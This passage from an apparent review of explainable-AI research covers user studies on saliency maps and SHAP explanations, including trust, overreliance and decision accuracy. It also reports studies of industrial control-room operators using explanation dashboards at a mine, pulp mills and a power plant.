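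### One kind of map per person

The workers and students in these two studies saw maps from different networks, which draws attention to differences in style. An operator would normally see only one kind. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested 166 people, nearly all graduates in information or communication technology, and showed each person maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop or LIME. LIME finds the most influential parts of an image by hiding different parts, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple model to the results.

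The participants worked through 12 object classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of such photographs the network classified correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs from the same class the network would get right. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers also scored the maps on seven mathematical metrics, including deletion, insertion and overlap with the object.

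| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics with the best score (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so asking users whether they trusted the system would give a developer no reason to prefer any method. People with Grad-CAM estimated the network's accuracy better than people with LIME or Guided Backprop, and they predicted its answers better than people with LIME. Guided Backprop did best on the mathematical metrics, so a developer who relied on those metrics would choose a method that helped users less than Grad-CAM did.

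The metrics also did not consistently predict what people understood. In the Guided Backprop group, people's estimates were better for classes whose maps had better deletion scores, but worse for classes whose maps did well on monotonicity, which is also meant to measure faithfulness. With only 12 classes, a few unusual ones could produce such patterns. Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backprop may suit audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Guided Backprop's failure in the randomisation test is a strong reason not to follow that suggestion.

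Grad-CAM's advantage may be partly due to presentation, because the researchers drew its heatmaps over a clearly visible photograph but showed Guided Backprop's maps without one. The advantage was small, and Kares and colleagues describe people's predictions about single photographs as only slightly better than chance. Even with the maps, people were wrong about more than a third of the photographs, yet they rated their satisfaction with the maps at nearly 4 out of 5.

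This experiment doesn't show whether maps raise trust in the first place, because every group saw maps.

### Explanations, no explanations and wrong explanations

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) includes the missing comparison, though for a different kind of software. Its 213 participants worked with Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by trying a few and predicting which to try next. They scored higher on a trust questionnaire when the software provided explanations than when it didn't. Trust scores did not differ significantly between visual, rule-based and ordinary-language explanations, which resembles the result from Kares and colleagues. Explanations raised ratings of the system's reliability and competence, but did not consistently raise ratings of how understandable and predictable it was.

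If an explanation raises trust through its content, an explanation of the wrong case should not have the same effect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this with written explanations. Participants judged how large a model's error was in each case. Everyone saw the inputs and their SHAP values. Some also read a language model's text about that case, and others read a text about a different case.

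| | No text | Text about this case | Text about another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Average confidence | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

Accuracy was practically the same in all three conditions. The matching text raised confidence significantly. The mismatched text raised it almost as much, though that increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two texts was not significant. The experiment used words rather than heatmaps, and confidence is not quite the same as trust in a model. It still shows why comparing maps with no maps isn't enough. If heatmaps taken from other alarms raised operators' trust just as much, the increase would have nothing to do with the reasons for the current alarm.

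In the wider literature, explanations have mixed effects on trust. Kares and colleagues cite a review by Rong and colleagues in which only about half of the studies that compared explanations with none, or with random ones, found that trust increased. In medical imaging, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reports four studies with a positive association, two with little or no effect and one without a clear result. Some of this evidence is self-reported. In one of the studies, about 70% of pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of trust ratings from people with and without explanations, because people may not know what changed their minds.

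Studies may disagree partly because they mix correct and incorrect AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* lists four studies in which explanations improved clinicians' trust-related attitudes, three in which they worsened them and three in which they had no effect. In two of the three studies where attitudes worsened, the AI had explained incorrect advice. Trust should fall when the advice is wrong, but a study that averaged over all its cases could count that fall as a failure.

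### Trust and agreement with one's own reading

Experts can compare a heatmap with what they see themselves. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 12 British radiographers who are qualified to write diagnoses. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of hands, arms and shoulders. They first marked any abnormality, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally the network's answer ("pathology" or "no pathology"). They rated their trust from 0 to 5 after the heatmap and again after the answer.

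Radiographers trusted the network more when its heatmap agreed better with their own markings. The correlation was 0.52 to 0.58, depending on the calculation method, compared with only 0.31 to 0.37 between trust and agreement with the network's answer. The radiographers disagreed with 46% of the heatmaps for abnormal cases, although the network's answers matched their diagnoses in 26 of 30 examinations. A network could therefore give the right diagnosis and still lose trust because its heatmap was in the wrong place.

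This loss of trust is reasonable if the heatmap is faithful, since a network that gets the right answer from the wrong part of the image may fail on the next patient. But Grad-CAM can misplace its highlights even when the network is sound, and the radiographers couldn't tell whether the network or the heatmap was at fault. They used the heatmap to judge the network, and almost none would have changed their own diagnosis because of the AI. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an interview study about cancer scans, similarly reports that one type of explanation raised radiologists' confidence when it matched what they had observed and lowered it when it exposed the AI's errors.

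An operator who can't interpret a raw vibration trace has no reading of their own to compare with the heatmap. The radiographers' results therefore apply best to pictures that operators can judge themselves, such as photographs of rust on a pipe.

### Physicians who moved faster without noticing

People's behaviour can change even when their stated opinions don't. In a randomised experiment in 2022, 220 physicians in the United States each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. Of these physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the advice, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. Radiologists had drawn the boxes by hand, so the experiment tested idealised highlights rather than Grad-CAM output.

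| | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. But physicians who saw boxes aligned with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called this faster alignment "simple trust", which they described as reliance without verification.

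The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong in both groups, and the small difference between them was not significant. Few cases had wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Each group received a different kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how physicians would have treated advice without one. A plant that only surveyed its operators about usefulness and confidence could miss a similar change in how quickly they accepted alarms.

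### What greater acceptance can cost

Even when maps increase the number of correct decisions, operators may become worse at catching mistakes. Suppose a classifier names the fault behind each of 200 pump alarms, and it is right about 170 and wrong about 30. These are invented results for operators with and without maps:

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right calls accepted (of 170) | 150 | 165 |
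| Wrong calls accepted (of 30) | 15 | 24 |
| All calls accepted | 165 | 189 |
| Classifier's errors caught | 15 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 165 | 171 |

With maps, the operators accept 97% of right calls and 80% of wrong ones, compared with 88% and 50% without maps, so they distinguish less well between the two. They still make six more correct decisions, mostly because they behave more like an operator who accepts every call without looking. Such an operator would make 170 correct decisions. Someone who measured only trust and overall accuracy would therefore recommend the maps.

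With the maps, operators override 15 fewer correct calls but accept nine more wrong ones. The plant is worse off if accepting a wrong call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as overriding a correct one. That could easily be the case if a wrong call sends the crew to the wrong part while the real fault gets worse.

The balance also shifts if the classifier deteriorates. Suppose a sensor drifts and only 120 of the next 200 calls are right, but the operators accept right and wrong calls at the same rates as before. They would make about 146 correct decisions without maps and 132 with them. Accepting nearly every call led to six more correct decisions while the classifier was good, but would lead to about 13 fewer once it is poor.

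### Trust after errors

Operators could limit this damage if they noticed that the classifier had become worse and trusted it less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that they would need feedback to do this. In four experiments with conversational advisers, people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. These advisers argued their case in conversation and showed no heatmaps, so the result may not fully apply to alarms.

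The main studies of trust in saliency maps give people little chance to learn from the classifier's errors. Selvaraju and colleagues left those errors out, and Kares and colleagues asked about trust only once, after all 12 classes. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin lesions, criticises measuring trust as one general attitude. It argues that researchers should compare people's judgements with the system's performance on individual cases and track how those judgements change with experience.

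*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a procedure that does much of this. A person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and its confidence, and makes a final decision. They learn whether they and the AI were right, and rate their trust from 0 to 10 based on everything so far. A researcher can use these ratings to measure how far trust falls after a mistake and how quickly it recovers. Repeating the procedure with and without heatmaps would show whether the maps reduce that fall. In a working control room, however, operators often learn the outcome late. A mechanic may not open the pump for several days, and if the operator dismissed the alarm, perhaps nobody will check the bearing.

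## Do saliency maps improve people's decisions?

Saliency maps sometimes help people make better decisions, but more often they make no measurable difference. Of the 68 user studies in Müller's review, 47 compared how well people did a task with and without maps. Maps improved performance in 26 of these studies, made no difference in 33 and did harm in 14. The counts overlap because a single study could find a benefit for some images and harm for others. They also don't show how large or reliable the effects were. Müller included studies with small samples and other flaws, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis.

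### Questions about the model and questions about the image

The results depended mainly on the task. Müller separates tasks about the AI, such as predicting which class a network will choose, from tasks about the image, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. A developer auditing a pump classifier is doing a task about the AI, while an operator deciding whether the pump is failing is doing something closer to a task about the image.

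In tasks where people had to assess the AI itself, saliency maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong. They helped most consistently when people had to find out whether a network relied on something it shouldn't, such as a background feature. People tend to assume that a network will classify an image correctly if they find it easy themselves, and a highlight in an odd place can correct that assumption. When the AI was right, maps often didn't help, and in some studies they made people's predictions about the AI worse.

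In tasks about the image, maps helped only when the AI was right. Müller cites a medical study by Sayres and colleagues (2019), in which maps improved physicians' diagnoses when the disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in normal images. Older experiments on visual inspection found the same pattern with simple markers. A marker in the right place helps people find a target, but a wrong one may lead them to report a target that isn't there or miss one that is.

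Both patterns make sense if a map mainly draws attention to the evidence for the AI's answer. The map would then help someone notice when the AI relied on bad evidence, but it would hinder someone trying to read the image when the AI is wrong, because it directs them to whatever supports the wrong answer.

Even in tasks about the AI, maps expose only some errors. Müller's clearest example is *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), in which Colin, Fel and colleagues ran three experiments. The participants always had to predict which class a network would choose, but the difficulty lay in a different place each time:

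| What people had to understand | Did maps help? |
|---|---|
| That the network relied on a bias | Yes |
| How the network told two similar kinds of leaf apart | Yes |
| Why the network confused two similar species of fox | No |

Müller suggests that saliency maps did not help with the fox images because the maps looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong. The maps helped less when the distinguishing features of two classes were more alike. The same would apply to two pump faults that affect the same stretch of the vibration trace.

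Saliency maps helped least with ordinary classification, the task most like an operator's. They usually did not help laypeople name everyday objects, tell similar birds apart or estimate the age of a face, nor did they usually help doctors read medical images. Experts looking for mines in sonar images did no better with maps. In the study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, maps made people worse at recognising dog breeds in photographs altered to fool the network.

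Müller attributes the few apparent successes in classification to weak comparisons. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2022), people chose between four classes labelled only with numbers, each with its own map. They did better than chance, but only the maps distinguished the options, so the result doesn't show that a map improves on a named prediction.

Saliency maps did help people learn to distinguish similar classes, and those who saw them as feedback during training did better in a later test. Maps also helped experienced chess players choose moves, but only with one of the three methods tested. The other two highlighted too few or too many positions and made the players perform worse. Both tasks depended heavily on knowing where to look.

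### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles to estimate the average effect. Participants made yes-or-no decisions about images, texts and tables of data. Some saw feature attributions, which include SHAP values and saliency maps. Others saw similar examples, or small changes to the input that would have changed the AI's answer.

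To combine experiments with different tasks, Haag used the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation. An SMD of about 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 moderate. These are the results for people who saw a prediction with an explanation:

| Compared with | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
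| The prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The prediction alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The prediction alone, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

If the share of correct decisions varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.52 means about five more correct decisions in a hundred, and an SMD of 0.09 means less than one more.

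The two comparisons differ so much because a person with no support lacks both the prediction and the explanation. Any improvement over that baseline may come entirely from the prediction. The effect of the explanation shows only in a comparison with AI-only support, where people see the prediction without an explanation. Invented figures for a control room show how the choice of baseline can change the conclusion:

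| Who decides | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 70 |
| Operator with the classifier's answer | 79 |
| Operator with the answer and a heatmap | 80 |
| Classifier alone | 85 |

A supplier could truthfully report that its explainable system improved operators' decisions by ten percentage points, even though the heatmap contributed only one of those points. The operators in the last row overrode the classifier more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Müller found that people with saliency maps usually did no better than the AI alone. When they did better, people with no maps or deliberately uninformative ones sometimes improved by a similar amount.

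The average of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants excluded afterwards and analyses not specified in advance. The average benefit over AI-only support was 0.05 in experiments at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the four high-risk experiments, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Even the upper end of the interval for low-risk experiments, 0.14, is below what is usually called a small effect.

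The analysis could understate the benefit of explanations, because some of the AI-only groups also saw how confident the AI was, which left less for an explanation to add. Effects varied between experiments, but most of the variation came from five unusual results. The average effect was almost the same without them, at 0.10.

When Haag compared feature attributions, examples and hypothetical changes directly, the differences were well within what chance would produce. This means attributions haven't been shown to work better, even though their result is statistically significant and those for examples (0.07) and hypothetical changes (−0.02) are not. Müller reports that saliency maps did worse in 19 of 25 studies that compared them with other explanations or with extended maps. Many of those studies came from researchers who were presenting the alternative and had an interest in finding it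 better.

The two reviews' findings are more consistent than their headline numbers make them look. Haag excluded experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, and Müller found most of the benefits in those tasks. Haag's small average effect therefore describes decisions about the world, which are the kind an operator makes.

### Judging alerts with SHAP

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 people to decide which of a classifier's flags were right, a task closer to an operator's work than naming objects. The participants were mostly students with a basic knowledge of explainable machine learning.

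In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged a classifier that flagged people as earning more than $50,000 a year. For each flagged person, the students saw five facts, the classifier's confidence and its average confidence over all cases. They judged ten people twice each, first without SHAP values and then with them. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

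A result like this often means only that the experiment was too small to detect a difference, so Weerts and colleagues ran a second test, which ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction. The fixed order should, if anything, have favoured SHAP, because the students had a second chance to think about the same person when they saw the SHAP explanation.

In the second experiment, 57 people judged a classifier that predicted pupils' results in mathematics from 13 facts. Each of two groups saw SHAP values for a different half of the cases. Again, accuracy did not differ significantly with and without SHAP values, and whether the values agreed with people's expectations had no detectable effect. But this experiment is weak evidence by itself, because its estimate was compatible with SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them.

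SHAP led participants to take more into account, but their accuracy did not improve. For one pupil whose absences had a large SHAP value, 11 of the 29 people who saw the value mentioned absences in their reasons, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. Weerts and colleagues found no case in which SHAP made people drop a fact that others had considered.

In written reflections after the first experiment, groups of students most often mentioned relying on the facts about the person, followed by the classifier's confidence. They took SHAP values that matched their expectations as evidence that the classifier was right, and mentally adjusted its confidence up or down when the values looked odd. One group, for example, discounted a low score because a capital gain had lowered it, when they expected a gain to raise it.

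This method works only if people know better than the classifier what each fact should mean. Most people have some basis for judging a five-fact description of a person's income, but they would have much less for judging a statistic such as the kurtosis of a vibration signal, which measures how strongly occasional peaks dominate the signal.

Weerts and colleagues were concerned that the students relied so heavily on the confidence score, because such scores are often poorly calibrated. A classifier that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often. But a well-calibrated score could be more useful than a map. Müller cites a study by Cau and colleagues (2023) in which confidence scores helped people adjust how often they agreed with the AI, whereas saliency maps made people agree more with unconfident predictions and less with confident ones.

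### Following wrong advice

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. 102 of them also saw SHAP values for a few features of the car. The researchers counted responses to right and wrong advice separately.

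The classifier was originally right about 98% of the time. The researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right for only half of the cars, no better than chance. They gave participants no feedback. On average, each person switched from a correct first answer to wrong advice 1.0 times and corrected a wrong first answer 0.6 times. The advice therefore made people slightly less accurate than if they had kept their first answers.

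Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can make people follow wrong advice more often, but the direct evidence for this is weak. The correlation between seeing SHAP values and switching to a wrong answer was 0.105, below the value of about 0.14 needed for statistical significance with 200 people. The correlation with switching to a right answer was 0.039.

Their conclusion rests instead on a questionnaire that people completed after the twelve cars. Those who saw SHAP values rated the AI as somewhat more transparent, and those who rated it as more transparent followed wrong advice more often. The researchers then split this second relationship into parts:

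| Link between perceived transparency and following wrong advice | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible for the result | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

On this reading, understanding the AI's reasons helps people reject bad advice, but it also makes the AI seem competent and shifts responsibility onto it, and these two effects together outweigh the first. The total effect on following right advice was 0.174, almost the same as for wrong advice, so people who found the AI transparent followed it more often but were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

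The experiment randomly assigned people to see SHAP values or not, but it could not assign their levels of perceived transparency, trust or responsibility, so the causal order could be different. For example, someone who had already followed the AI several times might afterwards describe it as competent and clear to justify those decisions. The experiment makes the proposed mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that SHAP values caused the harm.

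### A sign of competence

The benefits may be small partly because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Müller lists five studies in which maps increased agreement with the AI without making people more accurate. In one of them, by Maehigashi and colleagues (2023), maps that highlighted sensible areas led people to agree with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. Haag describes a similar result from Bansal and colleagues (2021), who highlighted words for people judging reviews and law-school questions. People were more inclined to accept advice that came with an explanation, regardless of how accurate the explanation was.

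Making the AI look competent can't fully explain how maps affect people's decisions. If it did, people should agree with the AI more in every case when they see maps, but in the study by Cau and colleagues they agreed less with its confident predictions. In the first SHAP experiment, seeing the explanations also hardly changed students' accuracy in either direction.

Haag's analysis also includes an experiment by Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023), in which visitors to a public art festival used an app to decide whether mushrooms were edible. Visitors who saw the AI's answer with a map of which parts of the picture had influenced it made better decisions than those who saw only the answer. The maps had no effect on their trust in the app or their acceptance of it, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

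### Whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments on many kinds of explanation and argues instead that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer. According to Müller, saliency maps rarely do this.

Two invented alarms illustrate when a heatmap does and doesn't help an operator check a classifier's answer. In the first, the classifier flags a stuck flow meter, and the heatmap highlights a stretch of the meter's trace. The operator sees that the reading stayed perfectly flat there while the pump changed speed, which confirms the fault. In the second, the classifier flags a bearing fault, and the heatmap highlights a burst of vibration. A damaged bearing, a loose cable or a passing forklift could each have caused the burst, so seeing it doesn't make the diagnosis any easier to check.

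Much of Müller's evidence fits this account. Maps helped people notice that a network was using the wrong part of a picture, because the location alone revealed the problem. They didn't help people estimate someone's age from a photograph. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look but couldn't tell how many years a wrinkle implied. Even distorted maps made little difference to their estimates, presumably because the maps didn't help with this task anyway.

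In the medical studies, being able to inspect the marked area didn't always prevent errors. Physicians in the study by Sayres and colleagues knew what disease looks like and could inspect the highlighted parts of a normal image, but they still diagnosed disease that wasn't there. A map that marks only evidence for an answer may encourage people to look for confirmation. Before accepting a bearing alarm, an operator would also need to check for evidence against it, such as a steady bearing temperature, and Grad-CAM's heatmap doesn't show that evidence.

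### What checking costs

People may not check an answer if checking takes too much effort, even when they are able to verify it. Suppose an operator needs three minutes to check an alarm, and accepting a false alarm wastes 30 minutes. Checking saves time only if more than 10% of alarms are false. If a heatmap cuts the check to one minute, the threshold falls to about 3%, so a sensible operator would check more often. But if the operator spends half a minute reading the heatmap and still has to do the full check, the threshold rises to about 12%, and the operator has less reason to check than without the heatmap.

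Müller found studies in which maps slowed down or overloaded people, including professional AI developers. Matschak and colleagues add a possible social explanation, that people who hold the AI responsible for the outcome have less reason to make the effort, however much is needed. Neither explanation accounts for the result with SHAP alerts. SHAP didn't help the students in the first experiment, but it didn't make the task harder for them either. On a nine-point scale, they rated their mental effort at 4.7 without SHAP and 4.8 with it, and Weerts and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than half a point.

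If the effort of checking matters, an explanation that makes checking easier should reduce overreliance. Haag's analysis contains a result that points this way. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a certain level, and showed some of them pictures of similar meals as an explanation. Those people became better at detecting the AI's errors and outperformed people who saw only its answer. The pictures probably made checking easier because people could compare the meals directly. For a pump alarm, the system could show a few earlier recordings with a confirmed diagnosis next to the current one. An operator could then compare the traces, although two vibration signals are much harder to compare by eye than two pictures of meals.

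Haag similarly uses cognitive fit theory to explain the variation between experiments. According to this theory, people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task, because they don't have to convert it first. The same AI explanation can then help with one task and hinder another. This is consistent with Haag's finding that the type of explanation made no detectable difference on average, but the analysis didn't measure fit, so it can't show that fit was the reason.

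### From laypeople and photographs to plants

These results should be applied to control rooms with caution, since few of the studies in either analysis involved control-room operators. Müller excluded studies of time series, so its counts cover only maps of photographs, scans and similar images. At least 62% of the studies it counted tested laypeople, most of them recruited online, and only six tested experts in the field the images came from. Haag's averages cover more kinds of data but measure only the share of correct decisions. They would therefore show no benefit from an explanation that led to the same decisions in half the time, although it could be valuable during a night shift.

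The mix of right and wrong advice also differs. The car-price classifier was wrong half the time by design, and Müller notes that user studies seldom distinguish between an AI's missed targets and its false alarms. In the earlier example of a plant with rare faults, the operator received about 110 alarms a week, 100 of them false. If heatmaps made the operator accept another 10% of both true and false alarms, the plant would catch about one more fault a week, but the operator would intervene needlessly about ten more times.

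## What have studies with control-room operators found?

Researchers have asked operators and air traffic controllers what they think of explanations, and have watched some of them use a dashboard. None of the studies in this table scored the participants' decisions.

| Setting | Participants | What they saw | Was the AI wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper mine and pulp mill | 14 operators | Importance of each sensor for a forecast | Not reported |
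| Pulp mill, later prototype | 5 operators | Sensor importance and similar past cases | Not reported |
| Coal-fired power plant | 5 operators | Sensor contributions, similar anomalies, expected trends, related alarms | Not reported |
| Air traffic control, experiment | 11 experts, 10 students | Map of the flight paths the software had tried | No deliberate errors reported |
| Air traffic control, interviews | 8 controllers | No explanation, only an imagined piece of advice | No working AI |

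At most 53 people took part in the five studies, ten of them students, and some pulp operators may have been in two. None of the studies compared operators' decisions with and without Grad-CAM or SHAP. The three plant studies belong to EXPLAIN, a publicly funded European research project, and all three involved researchers from ABB, a company that makes industrial control systems.

### Sensor importance at a mine and a pulp mill

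In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed a dashboard to eight operators from a copper mine and six from a pulp mill. At the mine, the software forecast the copper concentration in flotation, a process that separates copper minerals from ground rock. At the mill, it forecast the Kappa value, which indicates how much lignin remains in the pulp. In both processes, small adjustments can have large effects, which may take some time to appear.

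The forecasts came from a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for time series that calculates a weight for each sensor as part of its forecast. The dashboard showed these weights in a matrix labelled as feature importance. It also showed attention scores for each sensor, which marked the earlier moments the network weighted most heavily. Unlike SHAP values, the sensor weights don't add up to the forecast or show whether a sensor raised or lowered it.

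For *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) met each operator outside the control room for safety reasons. They asked the operators to describe what they saw on the screen before anyone explained it. Most operators did not understand the importance matrix at first glance. Those who knew less about AI commonly thought that an important sensor measured something that would cause the forecast value to change.

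Because of this misreading, the pulp operators wondered why Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. The current reading is useful for prediction even though it isn't a cause, because if Kappa is 31 now, 31 is a good first guess for the next reading. At the mine, the matrix also listed inputs that operators never work with, such as the day of the month, and they couldn't see why the model needed them. Some operators understood the matrix but disagreed with which sensors it ranked highest.

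The model could only forecast, but most operators also believed that it would adjust the important variables by itself to improve the result. A few thought it could act directly on the process, for example by changing the dose of chemicals at the mine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators were thinking of the automatic control functions already in their plants, some of which do calculate and apply doses. An operator with this belief may leave a deviation uncorrected because they expect the software to fix it.

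Another panel showed the accuracy of earlier forecasts as ranges around the predicted value. Some operators mistook these ranges for the limits within which the process should stay. Even after the researchers corrected this misunderstanding, operators generally didn't use the panel to judge how much to trust the forecast. This suggests that showing past accuracy may not prevent overreliance, though a clearer panel might have worked better.

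The importance matrix had one practical use, helping operators decide which sensors to examine first. The attention scores added little because they mostly repeated the same information.

### Guessing a hidden forecast

Brorsson and colleagues also tested whether operators could use the explanations to work out the model's prediction. They covered a new forecast with paper, left the explanations visible, and asked each operator to point to where the forecast line would go and say how many units it would rise or fall.

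Only four of 13 operators relied on the explanations, two of seven in the pulp process and two of six in flotation. All four had shown a better understanding of the explanations earlier in the session. The other nine read the sensors they normally rely on at work. The group sizes do not match the recruitment figures of six pulp operators and eight mine operators. They would match if the paper had swapped the two labels and one mine operator had skipped the task, but the paper reports neither, and the total would still be four of 13.

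The paper doesn't report how accurate the guesses were, and accuracy would have been hard to interpret. Suppose Kappa is 30, and an experienced operator sees from the temperature that it will rise to 33. If the model also predicts 33, the operator can guess its forecast correctly without understanding the matrix. The guess tests the operator's understanding only if the model wrongly predicts, say, 29, because an operator who understood its reasoning would then guess 29. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend that future tests balance correct and incorrect forecasts.

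At the mine, all eight operators had trouble finding the information they needed for this task because the dashboard did not include sensors they normally used. Better colours or a clearer matrix could not have fixed this problem. The researchers learned the cause only after asking several follow-up questions.

### Trust without the model's reasons

The interviews also covered trust, but they did not compare operators' trust with and without the importance matrix. A few operators said they would trust the model less if its forecasts turned out to be wrong. One said trust would increase if the dashboard let operators compare variables, as they already do in their control system. Operators also wanted an easy way to give feedback and learn how it affected the model.

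Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations should reflect the variables operators consider essential, "even if these variables do not align with the model's internal considerations". This would make an explanation more plausible to operators by making it less faithful to the model. Suppose pulp operators watch the digester temperature, while the model relies almost entirely on recent Kappa values. Highlighting the temperature would probably reassure the operators, but if the temperature sensor failed, they would distrust a forecast that hardly depended on it. If the recent Kappa readings were wrong, they might not realize that the forecast was affected.

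Developers could instead give the model the sensors that operators use and check whether it still forecasts as well. An importance matrix that accurately reflects the model might then look more familiar to operators. This would also have addressed the missing sensors at the mine.

### Similar cases from the past

*Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* describes a second EXPLAIN prototype, which Zhang, Methnani and colleagues based on how operators already solve problems. Before designing it, they observed and interviewed ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When a value drifts, the operators plot up to the last eight hours of data for related variables and look for an obvious cause. If they can't find one, they look for a similar situation from weeks, months or even a year earlier and check what worked then.

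The prototype explained a Kappa forecast that fell outside the desired range, which the researchers set at 27 to 32. It searched the historical data for the five most similar cases in which Kappa was within the range. Operators could plot the current sensor readings against those of a past case. A bar chart beside the plot showed how much weight the model had given each sensor in both cases.

The researchers call the past cases counterfactual explanations, but strictly, a counterfactual identifies a small change to the input that would be enough for the model to give another answer. The five past cases could differ from the present in dozens of ways, and the prototype didn't identify which differences mattered. If a past case had a lower temperature, a different kind of wood and a slower flow, an operator who lowered only the temperature might achieve nothing.

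Five pulp operators tried the prototype in February 2024. They answered some questions about the charts with help from the researchers, investigated the deviation, proposed actions and filled in a questionnaire. Four said the combination of past cases and sensor importance helped them better understand why the model had made its predictions. Three chose the past cases alone for finding out what to adjust, and one chose both.

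These results reflect only preferences, because nobody scored the proposed actions. The interviews suggest that the combination mattered less than the questionnaire results imply, since some operators relied mainly on the historical comparisons. Before accepting past cases as similar, they wanted details such as when the cases had happened and what else had been going on in the plant.

The prototype also matched some sensors to the wrong names and descriptions, both in the model and on the screen, and the researchers noticed too late to correct this. They told the operators about the fault and asked them to treat the prototype as a mock-up. All five operators still gave 6 out of 7 to a statement that they had understood the feature importance. They may well have understood what a bar meant in general, but they gave this high score even though some labels were wrong. Asking operators whether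 an explanation is clear therefore can't replace checking what they conclude from it.

### Anomalies at a power plant

The most favourable ratings come from operators at a power plant in Boxberg, Germany. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit and interviewed five of the operators in September 2023, during a training day at a simulator centre. The five ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked at the plant for 40 years. They watched a presentation of the dashboard as a group, and each then gave an interview of about 15 minutes.

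The software uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them. The developers trained it on data from normal operation, so it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The difference between a reading and its reconstructed value is the reconstruction error, and the software treats a large total error as an anomaly.

A ring-shaped chart shows each sensor's share of the total error. If the errors for a coal mill's motor current, coal flow and outlet temperature are 6, 3 and 1, for example, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. As in a SHAP display, the shares add up to the whole, but the calculation is much simpler. Because the network rebuilds every sensor's reading from the same summary, an abnormal motor current can also distort the rebuilt temperature. A healthy sensor can then receive a large share, and a technician may go to the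 wrong part of the mill.

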